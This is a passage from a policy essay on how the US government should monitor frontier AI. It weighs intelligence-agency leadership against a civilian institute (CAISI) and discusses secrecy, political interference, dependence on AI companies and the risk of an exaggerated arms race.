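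There is a good case for having the intelligence agencies monitor AI progress abroad. Only they can intercept messages and recruit sources, and a test result is often more informative when read alongside secret reports. They also have influence that CAISI lacks, since nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. It had apparently tested the technology behind Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the administration blocked access to them, and its head had reportedly been briefed on what the technology could do, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision.

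IFP would make CAISI the government's hub for AI expertise and have the Commerce Department lead on frontier AI. The NSA would advise companies on security, hunt for AI-driven attacks and tell CAISI how well models perform in the NSA's code-breaking work. Other departments would manage risks in the areas they know, as the Treasury would for banks. Under this plan, CAISI would make the technical judgments and could draw on experts in industry and academia. The plan's weakness is that Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth. Some lawmakers have therefore discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department.

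Secrecy is the strongest reason not to put an intelligence agency in charge. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that Executive Order 14409 does not require that Congress receive an unclassified summary of the NSA's classified testing and gives the government's auditors no role. Outside researchers cannot check whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. Many people who defend hospitals and power companies also lack the clearance to read the results.

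Hickok accepts that publishing the test would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But an agency can withhold those details and still publish the number of models it tested, its general method and the range of the results. A civilian institute can evidently have close ties to intelligence agencies and still publish independently. AISI publishes detailed evaluations while working closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI's interim director came from GCHQ, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister.

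Placing this work in a civilian agency offers little protection from political pressure, at least in Washington. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the White House's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. A law defining CAISI's duties would make such interference harder, but Congress has not passed one.

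Clayton's two jobs also conflict, because the head of the intelligence agencies should give the president judgments that are independent of policy, and Clayton promotes a policy as head of the Force. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal. An analyst who concluded that racing ahead was the greater danger would have to report that conclusion through him. The president could reduce the conflict by putting someone else in charge of the Force, or by letting the National Intelligence Council send its AI assessments to Congress without Clayton's approval.

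On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents. If the order covers intelligence assessments, analysts will need another term for AI that vastly exceeds human ability. Otherwise, readers will be unable to tell warnings about such AI from reports on ordinary AI software.

Dependence on the companies for models, data and former staff would be a problem for either kind of leader. IFP proposes letting CAISI pay AI companies for safety and security work, for example by subsidising their computing. This could give CAISI access, but an office that funds a company's safety team has a reason to judge that company favourably. OpenAI has lobbied to preserve CAISI's role. It may respect the centre's skill, but one would also expect a company to prefer an examiner that can neither block a release nor publish a critical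 report.

Critics of giving intelligence agencies the lead can also argue that it feeds rivalry. These agencies study adversaries, so they tend to present a danger to leaders as something an adversary is doing. Among IST's respondents, 54 per cent thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. An exaggerated report about a Chinese laboratory could help start a race that was not yet under way. In the late 1950s, American estimates greatly overstated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, and politicians used the supposed gap to demand more American missiles.

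Better intelligence also closed that gap, because satellite photographs had shown by late 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles. An agency that watches Chinese AI carefully could likewise find that a feared programme is small, stalled or aimed at something else. It could also support an agreement by checking that both sides kept to it. To do either, its analysts must be free to report reassuring findings about a rival, and to report American accidents in the same document as foreign threats.

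A civilian institute with duties set by law would therefore test models and receive reports from American companies, while the intelligence agencies would collect intelligence abroad. Staff from both would work in the monitoring unit and write joint assessments that state any disagreements.
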